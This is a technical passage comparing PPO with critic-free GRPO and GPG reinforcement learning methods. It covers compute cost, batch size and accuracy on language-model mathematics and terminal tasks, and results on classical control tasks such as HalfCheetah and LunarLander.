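The critics also had information that the policy lacked: the reference answer and a worked solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state on the terminal tasks. In mathematics, a critic without this information explained 53 per cent of the variance in reward at the last token, compared with 97 per cent for a critic with it, but average test accuracy differed by at most 0.3 points. Wei and colleagues made this check only in mathematics, so PPO's lead on the terminal tasks may depend more on the extra information.

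### What the same accuracy cost

A larger batch takes more GPU time to generate, so a critic can save more time than it uses by making a smaller batch sufficient. On the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and batches of 128 scored 33.8 per cent after an estimated 91 hours of H100 GPU time. GRPO needed batches of 512 and 342 hours to reach 32.9 per cent. The PPO figure excludes about 50 hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. Adding all of it to this one run gives 141 hours, still less than half of GRPO's total.

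These scores come from two public benchmarks, where PPO matched GRPO at about a quarter of the cost. But on 500 held-out tasks from the same collection as the training tasks, GRPO's longer run scored 61.5 per cent and PPO scored 56.1.

At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18 to 29 per cent less GPU time. Generation made up about 80 per cent of GRPO's total, as in the case above where G is 4T and dropping the critic saves a sixth. The saving here was slightly larger, probably because GRPO also skipped training on groups with identical rewards.

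It is less clear that the larger batch was worth the extra episodes. On the public benchmarks, PPO with α = 1.5 scored 38.8 per cent with batches of 512, almost the same as GRPO's 38.9 with four times as many episodes. On the held-out tasks, however, GRPO with batches of 2,048 scored 70.8 per cent, compared with 62.3 for the same PPO run. Each result comes from a single seed, so either comparison could be misleading.

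In mathematics, GRPO with batches of 1,024 had the highest average score and needed less compute than any run with larger batches. It scored only 0.2 points higher than PPO with α = 0.5, so GRPO's advantage there is mainly that it needs less compute. At the smallest batch sizes, PPO with α = 0.1 was among the methods that needed the least compute to reach a given score.

These figures count only GPU time. The simulated computer systems for the terminal agents add an expense roughly proportional to the number of episodes, as would paid tools or a judge model. These expenses strengthen the case for a critic if it reduces the number of episodes; otherwise, they make GRPO's saving a smaller share of the total cost.

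Every run in a setting also had the same number of updates, so a smaller batch meant less data as well as a noisier gradient. The policy's learning rate stayed the same across batch sizes. A small-batch GRPO run might catch up with more updates or a better learning rate, so the experiments do not show the minimum training each method needs to reach a given score. They also do not show how model size affects the comparison, since each language task used only one starting model.

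### GRPO in classical control

Two studies from 2025 tried critic-free methods on standard simulated tasks and reached opposite conclusions. In *Learning Without Critics?*, de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) found that PPO clearly beat GRPO on four of the five tasks they tested, including HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid. They gave each method a million simulation steps and ran ten seeds. Each GRPO group consisted of eight episodes run in parallel.

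De Oliveira and colleagues also tried no baseline, a running average and a plain batch mean, all of which performed about as well as GRPO. PPO led on every task except CartPole, a short task of balancing a pole on a cart, where it often reached the maximum score and then got worse. They did little tuning, so PPO might have led on CartPole too with better settings.

PPO had advantages in this comparison besides its critic's baseline. It updated the policy after every 128 steps in each simulation, because the critic could estimate the reward from the rest of the episode. The critic-free methods had to wait for episodes to finish. A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a million steps gave PPO about 980 batches and GRPO only 125.

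These tasks also give a reward after every action. GRPO multiplied every action's score vector by a single advantage based on the whole episode, including rewards received before that action. None of the critic-free methods learned HalfCheetah when they weighted early and late rewards equally. GRPO did best when it discounted later rewards by 10 per cent per step. Text with one final reward has no earlier rewards to add noise, so these results overstate how much a language model would lose without a critic.

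Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Group Policy Gradient*, removed part of this handicap. Their method, GPG, counts only the rewards that come after an action. It subtracts the average of those rewards over all parallel episodes at the same time step. They trained GPG and PPO for 200 iterations with different numbers of parallel simulations, using four training seeds:

| Parallel simulations | HalfCheetah, GPG | HalfCheetah, PPO | LunarLander, GPG | LunarLander, PPO |
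|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,032 | 1,346 | 74 | 118 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 736 | 76 | 158 |
| 32 | 1,941 | 1,142 | 170 | 158 |
| 128 | 2,774 | 1,517 | 257 | 201 |

In LunarLander, the policy has to land a spacecraft safely. PPO did better on both tasks with four simulations, but GPG did better with 128. Wei and colleagues later found the same reversal. More simulations also meant more data per iteration. For a fixed total number of simulation steps, Chen and colleagues generally got better results from fewer simulations and more updates, so GPG's advantage matters most when simulations are easy to run in parallel.

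GPG differs slightly from GRPO, however. On LunarLander, using one average for all time steps did consistently worse than using a separate average for each. With enough simulations, averaging only over similar states at the same time step helped further. Such averages partly replace a critic, since they estimate the future reward from a particular kind of situation. For a text with a single reward at the end and no discounting, the average for each token position is the mean reward of the responses that are at least that long, which is nearly the same as the group mean.

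### Why the results differ

De Oliveira and colleagues used eight long episodes per batch, a setting in which Wei and colleagues also found that PPO leads. The HalfCheetah results are harder to reconcile, because GPG overtook PPO with 16 simulations, yet in the later study lightly bootstrapped PPO was still ahead of GRPO with 65,536 episodes of 200 actions.

Part of the difference is probably due to how much PPO bootstraps. Chen and colleagues kept PPO's standard settings, which usually include λ = 0.95. For an episode of 200 actions, VAPO's formula gives the same λ with α = 0.1. That setting bootstraps heavily, and it lost its lead from 256 episodes onwards. The rewards also differ, since GPG could use a reward after every action, whereas Wei and colleagues gave GRPO only the total at the end.

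De Oliveira and colleagues also found that groups of eight generally did better than larger ones, even after the same number of iterations. They suspect that the larger groups mixed episodes with unrelated starting states. But eight episodes chosen at random are on average just as varied as sixty-four, and GPG improved with more simulations although its groups also mixed starting states. The cause is still unclear. This mixing does not occur with language models, where every response in a group answers the same prompt.

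Other comparisons with language models partly fit the pattern. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, PPO beat GRPO on multi-turn tasks but not in mathematics. Training with Qi and colleagues' critic beat Dr. GRPO at a batch size of 1,024, although Wei and colleagues found a tie in mathematics at that size. The difference may be due to the longer responses in Qi and colleagues' experiments or to their redesigned critic.

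In Venkatraman and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, however, an ordinary critic did worse than the group mean even with a batch of only 64. A small batch therefore favours PPO only if the critic becomes accurate early enough. Wei and colleagues made that more likely by pretraining their critics and giving them hidden information.
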